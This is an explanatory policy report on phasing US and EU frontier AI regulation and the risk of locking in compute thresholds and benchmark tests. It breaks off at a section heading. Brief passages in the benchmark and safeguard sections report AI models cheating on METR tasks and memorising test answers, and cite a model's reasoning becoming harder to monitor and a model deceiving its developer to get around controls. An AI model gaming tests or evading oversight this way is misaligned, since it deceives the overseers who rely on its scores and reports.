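# Regulating frontier AI in stages, domain by domain, without locking in technical standards

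## What phased regulation is and how a technical standard gets locked in

Phased regulation of artificial intelligence introduces duties on AI developers at different times, usually so that binding rules cover the best-understood dangers first while the others are still being studied. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers divide the dangers of these models into risk domains, each a kind of severe harm that the law treats as a unit. Examples include biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over a model, and the use of AI to do AI research.

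A phase is a step at which new duties, domains or checks begin to apply. It can start on a set date or after an event, such as a regulator certifying that enough auditors exist. The duties include technical conditions, which are the specific numbers, tests, methods and safeguards that a rule requires or uses to decide whom it covers. The best-known technical condition in American law is the threshold in the New York and Illinois statutes, which cover a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

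Much of the case for phasing rests on a worry about what economists call lock-in. A standard is locked in when it stays in use although people know of a better one, because changing it costs too much or nobody has the power or motive to do so. Tests for some domains are new, so a number that legislators set early may still bind developers when everyone concerned would choose a different one.

### The law in early December 2026

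Three American states have frontier AI statutes. California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with the first state law to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, already in force, phases in its own duties.

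Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on June 2, lets developers choose to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence. A lawyers' note on Mondaq suggests that refusing could harm a developer's reputation and draw official scrutiny, enough to make the scheme nearly compulsory. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in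 the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities take over in January 2027 and fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP reports no agreement on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

The main federal proposals, in a line each:

- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joins transparency and audit duties to preemption, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.
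- The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from the same two members, would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license independent verifiers, outside bodies that check a developer's safety practices.
- Trahan's unpublished revision of that bill would, on the account that Lau and colleagues relay from Politico, preempt only weaker state laws.
- In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asks Congress to adopt the common core of the state laws, preempt state rules on the same risks, and build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.
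- In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes binding federal minimums, government examiners and an expiry date nine years after enactment.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
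- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

Published accounts disagree on two of the dates. Crowell & Moring put the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, but that was the month of the wider discussion draft. The sponsor's release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the bill history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) both give July 23. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates OpenAI's blueprint to June 2 but also places it a day after the executive order, which Trump signed on June 2. The blueprint itself is dated June 2 and cites the order, so the order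 came first that day.

### What can be phased

Two proposals can both be described as phased and have little in common, because any of four things can change over time: the domains covered, the strictness of the duties, the developers covered, and who checks compliance.

The June executive order starts with a single domain, and the classified benchmark it sets up measures only cyber capability. ARI's blueprint would bring in all five of its domains at once, by statute. A regulator could later add a domain but never remove one.

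The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* introduces stricter requirements in stages. A large developer must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, and a year later must publish a safety framework, comply with it and submit to the audit. The same timetable applies to every domain in the act. OpenAI's plan for CAISI also becomes stricter in stages, but depends on a condition instead of a date. Evaluation before release would become compulsory once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to do it. Even then, CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

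The range of developers covered can also widen or narrow. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into tiers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish a framework and hire an auditor to test its compliance with that framework. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and a licensed verifier must also assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. A company that grows into the "large" tier once the law is established has 90 days to comply, so the phase begins for that company when it meets the revenue and spending thresholds.

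ARI's blueprint has the fullest plan for who does the checking. At first, government examiners would do all of it. Later, each developer would face two examinations in every domain, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier the developer chooses. In the final phase, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. The shift would happen one domain at a time, and only where an official certifies that accredited verifiers have enough capacity. The government would keep a share of examinations throughout, and it alone would judge whether a framework is good enough.

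ARI's blueprint has three phases, but it does not do what many people want phasing to do, because all five domains would come under federal minimum standards in the same cycle. A poor test for manipulation could become a fixed requirement alongside a good test for pathogens, regardless of who ran the examinations.

### Where a requirement sits

How long a technical condition lasts depends a good deal on whether it is written into a statute, an agency rule, a technical standard or a company framework.

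Statute is normally the hardest to change, because changing a number requires a new act. The Illinois agency that administers the law cannot change the 10²⁶ figure, but it can recommend amendments in an annual report to the legislature, the first due by January 1, 2029. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's financial regulator has the same advisory role from January 2028. That regulator also has broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the definition of a frontier model stays in the statute.

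Legislatures sometimes move quickly, though. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with an agreement already in place to amend it. By the end of March, before the act had taken effect, the legislature had repealed the whole article and replaced it.

An agency rule is easier to revise than a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Each revision would go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes objections and answers them. The agency would then have to defend the result if somebody sued. But an agency can make only the changes the statute allows. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. It also tells the Under Secretary to take account of algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers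 build a given capability with less computing power. That would normally be a reason to lower a threshold, but only Congress could do that.

Bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization publish technical standards. Their committees can revise these standards without a legislature, and the standards bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. How well a law keeps up with revisions depends on how it refers to the standard. The New York and Illinois acts require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus practices. Neither act names a specific document, so the duty changes as practice changes. A rule that cites one dated edition continues to apply that edition until the agency amends the rule.

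A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. New York and Illinois require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and to comply with the current version. New York backs this with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These rules don't prevent a developer from loosening its commitments. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own promises in the past two years.

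Most technical conditions in the United States are now set at this company level. The New York and Illinois laws set the 10²⁶ figure, a revenue line of $500 million, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and a definition of catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). They leave the choice of tests and danger thresholds to developers. The laws therefore contain little that could be locked in, but they also provide no way to determine whether a framework is any good. ARI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want agencies to make some of those choices by rule. That would answer the complaint about adequacy, but it would also create the first federal conditions that could remain in force after they stop being useful.

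### The theory of lock-in, and an objection

The idea of lock-in comes from the economics of technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s, when early machines jammed easily. By the time the machines improved, typists had learned QWERTY, so employers bought machines that typists could use, and schools taught the layout employers had bought. David identified three conditions behind this: the parts of the system worked only with each other, each new user made the layout cheaper for the next, and retraining typists was expensive.

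W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled the argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order, half of them leaning towards A and half towards B. A buyer who leans towards A gets a + r·n_A from choosing A and b + r·n_B from choosing B, where a is larger than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. While the counts stay close, buyers choose the technology they lean towards. Once B leads by more than (a − b)/r, even the buyers who lean towards A choose B, and from then on nobody chooses A. An equivalent threshold exists for A's lead over B. The lead moves randomly between the two thresholds and eventually crosses one with probability one, so the chance order of early buyers determines which technology wins.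 If r is zero, there are no thresholds and both technologies survive.

The winner can be the worse technology. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a return of 10 from A and 4 from B, but after a hundred adoptions A would yield 20 and B would yield 34. Each buyer in turn sensibly picks A because it yields more at the time, so B never gets the adoptions it needs to overtake A.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the trials that supposedly proved the rival Dvorak keyboard superior. They found serious flaws in the best-known one, a wartime US Navy study, and a possible conflict of interest, since August Dvorak was a naval officer and an expert in such studies. A 1956 government trial gave no reason to retrain typists. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues more generally that history often decides which standard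 prevails, and people may later wish it had gone otherwise, but neither fact shows that there was avoidable waste. If B will be worth 34, its owner can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money later. If switching would cost more than it gains, keeping the existing standard is the right decision.

A bad legal standard can last where a bad product would lose its customers. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how a better standard can replace a worse one, but this requires someone who profits from the better standard and is free to offer it. Nobody owns a statutory threshold, and a developer that devises a better test cannot substitute it for the one the law requires, so it has to run both. The demand for evidence still applies to law. Anyone who says that a rule has locked in should be able to name the better rule and show that the gain would exceed the cost of changing. There is no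 clear case yet in American frontier AI law, since the oldest of the three statutes has been in force for eleven months. Of the reasons given below to expect lock-in, some are much better supported than others.

### Six ways it happens

*Sunk compliance cost.* A developer that has built tests, hired staff and trained managers for one rule must pay again to meet another. Every regulated firm therefore has a reason to prefer the old rule, because following it now costs less than switching, whatever the firm has already spent. New York was able to replace its entire statute in a few months, probably in part because the duties were not yet in force. If the state made the same amendment in the spring of 2029, companies would have two years of procedures to protect.

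*Installed testing tools and auditors.* Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would get its licence by submitting a plan that names its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and could lose the licence for departing from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. It would therefore have good reason to keep using its original tests. Apparently to counter this, the Act also requires the plan to explain how the methods will keep pace with the technology, and requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence once the methods are obsolete. It is unclear whether an official would close one of only a handful of verifiers on that ground. This kind of lock-in is only a prospect for now, because ARI finds that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists.

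*Incumbents who gain from the present rule may defend it.* Large developers probably gain because the rules stay close to what they already do. The usual explanation, that large firms welcome costly rules because small rivals cannot afford them, fits poorly here because the state laws place their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also traces how compulsory outside checks were dropped from the New York bill after fierce opposition, and how they were added to the California bill and later removed. This shows that developers can resist a stricter rule, but not that they would resist a better one of equal cost, and OpenAI itself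 warns against "locking today's industry structure into law".

There is strong evidence that copying by other jurisdictions helps lock in a standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and share one definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois repeats New York's definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together set a de facto national standard. Copying saves developers money, but a state that improves its definition breaks the match with the others, which is Arthur's r applied to legislatures. CSIS traces thresholds like the 10²⁶ figure to an executive order of President Biden's. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, but the figure remains in use. Officials in New York and Illinois can still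 provide a way out by recognising a federal rule as equivalent. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state law, though in New York this covers only the duty to report incidents.

*Slow amendment.* A rule can stay in force simply because the legislature never gets around to changing it. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no later step. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January lapses, and its sponsors must start again. An amendment to a future federal statute would have to go through the same process and compete for time with Congress's other business that year.

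Courts and insurers can lock in a standard by treating it as due care. After an accident, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and a published standard is the obvious measure. American courts ordinarily treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, but not as proof. Common practice doesn't settle the question either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for lacking working radio receivers, although the trade had not generally adopted them. Legislators can remove this pressure to do more than the standard requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the law that passed, would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it caused the harm intentionally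 or recklessly. An insurer that priced its cover on the same documents would reinforce the effect. A developer with this protection gains little in court or on its premiums by adopting a better method, and takes on some risk by leaving the recognised one. ARI's blueprint avoids this by giving a compliant developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour.

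## How quickly technical conditions for AI go out of date

Lock-in does harm only when a condition stays in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. Before writing a condition into a rule, a drafter can therefore ask how long it is likely to stay useful. That depends on what the condition is meant to identify and how fast the technology changes. For a compute threshold, the useful life is easy to calculate, but the inputs are uncertain. The useful life of a test is harder to predict because a test can turn out to have been faulty from the start.

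### Two compute thresholds, ten times apart

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. In frontier AI, legislators worry about dangerous capabilities but measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that this measure is attractive because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders have some ways of checking it, and it rises with cost, so the rule falls mainly on well-funded companies.

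The main laws and proposals set their thresholds for training compute at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes the same figure, but would cover a developer only if its annual AI revenue also exceeds $500 million or its annual budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws use 10²⁶. ARI would combine 10²⁶ with at least $100 million of spending on training in the past year.

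The EU has no financial test, so its lower compute threshold catches many more models as training runs grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that in July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially been reported above 10²⁵, and estimates put a few others there, including GPT-4. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Anthropic's version would cover few companies however many models passed 10²⁵, because it limits coverage mainly through revenue and spending tests.

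A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time. As training runs get bigger, it covers models that are now far behind the frontier. Algorithms also improve, so developers can reach a given capability with less compute, and a model that legislators would have wanted to cover falls below the threshold.

### Estimating how long a threshold lasts

The second kind of failure is easier to calculate. Suppose a capability takes C operations to reach today, and that number falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, it takes C/gᵗ operations. A threshold of T operations stops covering the capability when C/gᵗ drops below T, which happens after log(C/T)/log(g) years.

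If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations now and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, which the EU threshold still just covers. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, it will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is below the EU threshold. At either rate, the American threshold stops covering the capability almost at once because it starts with no margin. Setting the threshold ten times lower keeps the capability covered for about two years longer at the slower rate and about fifteen months longer at the faster one.

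Nobody knows g very well. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, a 2024 estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate 6-fold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

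That range is so wide because the estimate is sensitive to a number that Ho and colleagues had little data to measure. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks, then assumed that capability equals k·log(compute) + b, where k is the gain in capability from extra compute and b rises as algorithms improve. To find k, they needed families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data on only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure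 but found no good reason to leave it out.

The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after two years | Time until a 10²⁵ threshold misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 years |
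| 3 times | Close to the 2024 estimate for language models | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 50 times | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even a precise average rate of progress would be an unreliable guide to any particular two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design used in today's language models. If progress comes in such jumps, a threshold that has worked for years could become outdated within months. The paper also finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small training runs, a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues assume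 that the rate is the same at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

### What the threshold is for

There is good evidence that training compute still identifies frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the scale of training compute. Between the first and last periods in the data, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

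Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Someone had already reached that score in January 2023, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 6 a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' central figure. That score is far below any capability that worries legislators, though, and the same rate may not hold for models near 10²⁶. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, a spread four times the gap between the European and American thresholds.

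These findings support the advice of Erben and colleagues to use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to give up trying to track a fixed level of capability. A regulator trying to identify the most advanced models has to keep raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, while one trying to catch every model that could help with, say, a biological weapon has to keep lowering it. Nobody can tell whether an old threshold is now too low or too high unless its purpose is stated.

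France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. A higher threshold makes sense if the rule is for the frontier, but if it is for a fixed capability, raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would remove the year or two of margin calculated above.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

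Both thresholds date from when developers improved their models mostly by scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major AI regulation depends on that pattern continuing. He wrote in January 2025, amid reports that the latest large training runs had disappointed their developers, though he acknowledged that others disputed those reports.

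By then OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that o1 does better on many tasks when it has more computing power at the moment of use, which a training threshold doesn't count. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the bill with a 10²⁶ threshold that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

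Mertens and colleagues find that compute was still the dominant factor at the frontier well after o1 appeared, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. But they calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data, which leaves out the computing power used when the model runs. Any benefits from that computing power would show up in their results as the efficiency of a developer or a model. Their data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

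It has also become harder to say what training compute includes. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the stages after pretraining once took about 1% of the total and that observers now put them at 10–20%. They ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. They also ask whether the law would cover a new model that stays below the threshold but uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. A legislature could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to choose the answer that exempted it. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different had they written a year earlier.

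ARI and Anthropic both accept that compute may stop working as a proxy and suggest adopting a threshold based on capabilities later. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would solve the problem. They argue that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better than compute, and that a rule that applies only once a model is demonstrably dangerous takes effect too late to gather evidence about the danger. Their objection is strong against a rule triggered only by capability, but weaker against one that covers a developer early and uses capability to decide when stricter duties begin.

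Officials knew from the start that the numbers were provisional. The Biden administration intended the Commerce Secretary to replace the 10²⁶ figure in its order, as Caputo points out. EU legislators called for an "initial threshold" that officials would adjust as algorithms and hardware improved, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update.

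### Tests as legal yardsticks

A rule could instead refer to a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and Ho and colleagues offer a way to estimate how quickly. In their model, a score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, and a benchmark distinguishes well between models only on the steep part, roughly between scores of 10% and 90%. Moving from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of 4.4/α units, where α is the steepness of the curve. Frontier models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark stays useful for about 8/α years. A benchmark with α = 4 would be useful for about two years.

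Legislators would most want the estimate for a new benchmark on which models still score badly, because drafters would naturally choose one to leave room for progress. But the estimate is least reliable for such a benchmark, because nearly all the results sit on the flat bottom of the curve and give little evidence of its shape or how far away the steep part is.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard test software. A legislator who saw the March result might have chosen 50% as a suitably distant threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. Models passed that threshold in about six months, roughly the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department just to issue its first requirements, and before companies would have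 prepared for such a rule. The rule would also have needed to name the test software, because Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that managed the model's memory differently.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became unreliable for other reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that faulty tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so the same score could reflect different levels of coding ability.

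The faulty problems that OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored as low as 84%. If a law had required extra safeguards for models scoring 90% or more, a model that had memorised the expected answers could have triggered the requirement while a more capable one did not. The law would also have given developers a reason to keep reporting the score after researchers had stopped trusting it.

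METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show that a measurement can be ambiguous even when the tasks are sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports the "time horizon" of a model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol it gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, all from the same runs. The estimates differ only in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is shorter if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes.

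Suppose a rule applied stricter duties to any model with a horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under one scoring method and covered under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every five months, so the choice of scoring method would have moved the start of the duties by nearly two years. Lawyers would have to argue over how to score cheating in the test, when the test's designers had not settled on a single answer.

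### Safeguards and more durable duties

Safeguards can also become less effective. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour, had become less reliable to monitor. A law that relied on such monitoring would have kept requiring it, and a developer could have complied in full while the monitoring provided less and less protection. We can't calculate how long such a requirement would stay useful, because the decline has no equivalent of g and depends on how developers choose to train their models.

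Some duties should go out of date much more slowly. All three state laws require developers to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to do so, Anthropic proposes 15 days for reports to the government, and ARI asks for prompt reports. A better algorithm doesn't make these deadlines meaningless, because the duty begins with an event, such as a theft or an injury, whatever kind of model was involved.

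Protecting a model's weights is similar. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so they will be worth stealing for as long as developers build models this way. Specific defences will go out of date, so Anthropic proposes a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and tested regularly by attempts to break in, without prescribing a product or an encryption method. ARI and Anthropic also want each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. That duty depends on how companies work, which changes slowly.

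There is still little evidence about which AI rules last, because the state laws are new and the ARI and Anthropic documents are only proposals. Better evidence comes from banking and insurance, where Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American regulators supervise the firm as a whole, particularly where risky products change quickly. This is a reason to expect duties on a company to outlast duties tied to a model's properties, but it doesn't show that they prevent more harm. A named officer can sign a bad safety framework, and these duties last partly because they leave the hardest technical questions open.

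Parts of incident-reporting duties can also go out of date. Anthropic's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A developer can report that only if it notices, and one that relies on reading the model's reasoning may notice less than it used to. The duties also depend on the threshold that decides who owes them. A company that trains a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations has no duty to report incidents under a state law that starts at 10²⁶, even if the law defines "incident" well.

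Ball and Ramakrishnan would address this by covering companies according to their total yearly spending on AI R&D. A company could not escape the rules by training one model more efficiently, and nobody would have to decide which operations counted as training. A spending test would still miss a small company that reached a dangerous capability cheaply. Mertens and colleagues' 50-fold fall suggests that doing so gets easier with time, at least once the largest developers have reached that capability.

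## Weighing a binding rule now against further study

A regulator who suspects that today's tests are flawed can bind developers now and correct the rule later, but the rule may lock in a bad test. Gathering evidence first leaves people less protected in the meantime. Governments have faced the same choice over nuclear power, forests and pollution, and scholars who studied those cases worked out when the benefits of delay outweigh its harms.

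### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can still change how it develops but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

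If legislators wait, companies and their customers build around AI models that may be dangerous, but legislators who act early can entrench a wrong rule. Genus and Stirling describe such a case from the 1930s, when the limit for safe exposure to lead was set wrongly because it relied on the findings of one dominant authority. Only a few organisations design tests for dangerous AI capabilities, so one group's mistake could spread in the same way.

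Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistake the decision's "control cost". Where nobody can estimate it, he advised choosing the option with the lowest fixed costs. A legislator can likewise ask how soon a mistake in a draft rule would show and what it would cost to fix.

Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but rarely absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators can write rules for it without fully understanding how it works. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand, but a few competent organisations ran them, and regulators could require several layers of protection. According to the article, the difficulties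 are worst with unfamiliar causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and diffuse, poorly defined capabilities.

General-purpose AI as a whole fits that last description, though a single risk domain may not. A pathogen designed with a model's help would still infect people in ways that biologists understand. The article also observes that regulation usually starts late and then catches up, as it did with car exhaust. Catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime does not include collapse or permanent loss.

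### When waiting has value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that standard cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming. They called the missing value "quasi-option value" or "option value".

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. Farming has a known return, while the forest may or may not contain valuable genetic material. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but a government that waits can find out what the forest contains before deciding whether to clear it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of the forest with the value of the farm, so it leaves out the value of deciding later with better information.

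Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of waiting as the difference between two quantities. If K is the future benefit of keeping the forest and C the future benefit of clearing it, option value is

E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]),

where E means the expected value today. The first term is what a government can expect if it learns K and C before it chooses. The second is what it can expect if it has to choose now on the averages. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if nothing the government could learn would change its choice. As Fisher stresses, postponing a decision is worthless to somebody who learns nothing by waiting, and information is worthless to somebody who is no longer free to act on it.

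These results are consistent with governments making some irreversible decisions. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but the remaining benefits may still be large enough to justify it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher expressly rejected the conclusion that governments should avoid such decisions.

Fisher and Hanemann also consider information that appears only if somebody acts. An oil company can't find out whether a field is worth developing without drilling some wells, which is a reason to drill a few now. But biologists can study the medicinal value of forest plants without clearing the forest. Both situations occur in AI regulation. Researchers can investigate whether a test predicts real danger without making the test compulsory, and uncertainty about that favours further study. But they may not find out how developers would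 manipulate the test, or what compliance would cost, until the result has legal consequences. That uncertainty favours binding developers in a limited way.

There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. For a regulator, the equivalent questions are how much harm a rule would prevent and how likely the rule is to be right.

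### Harm that nobody can undo

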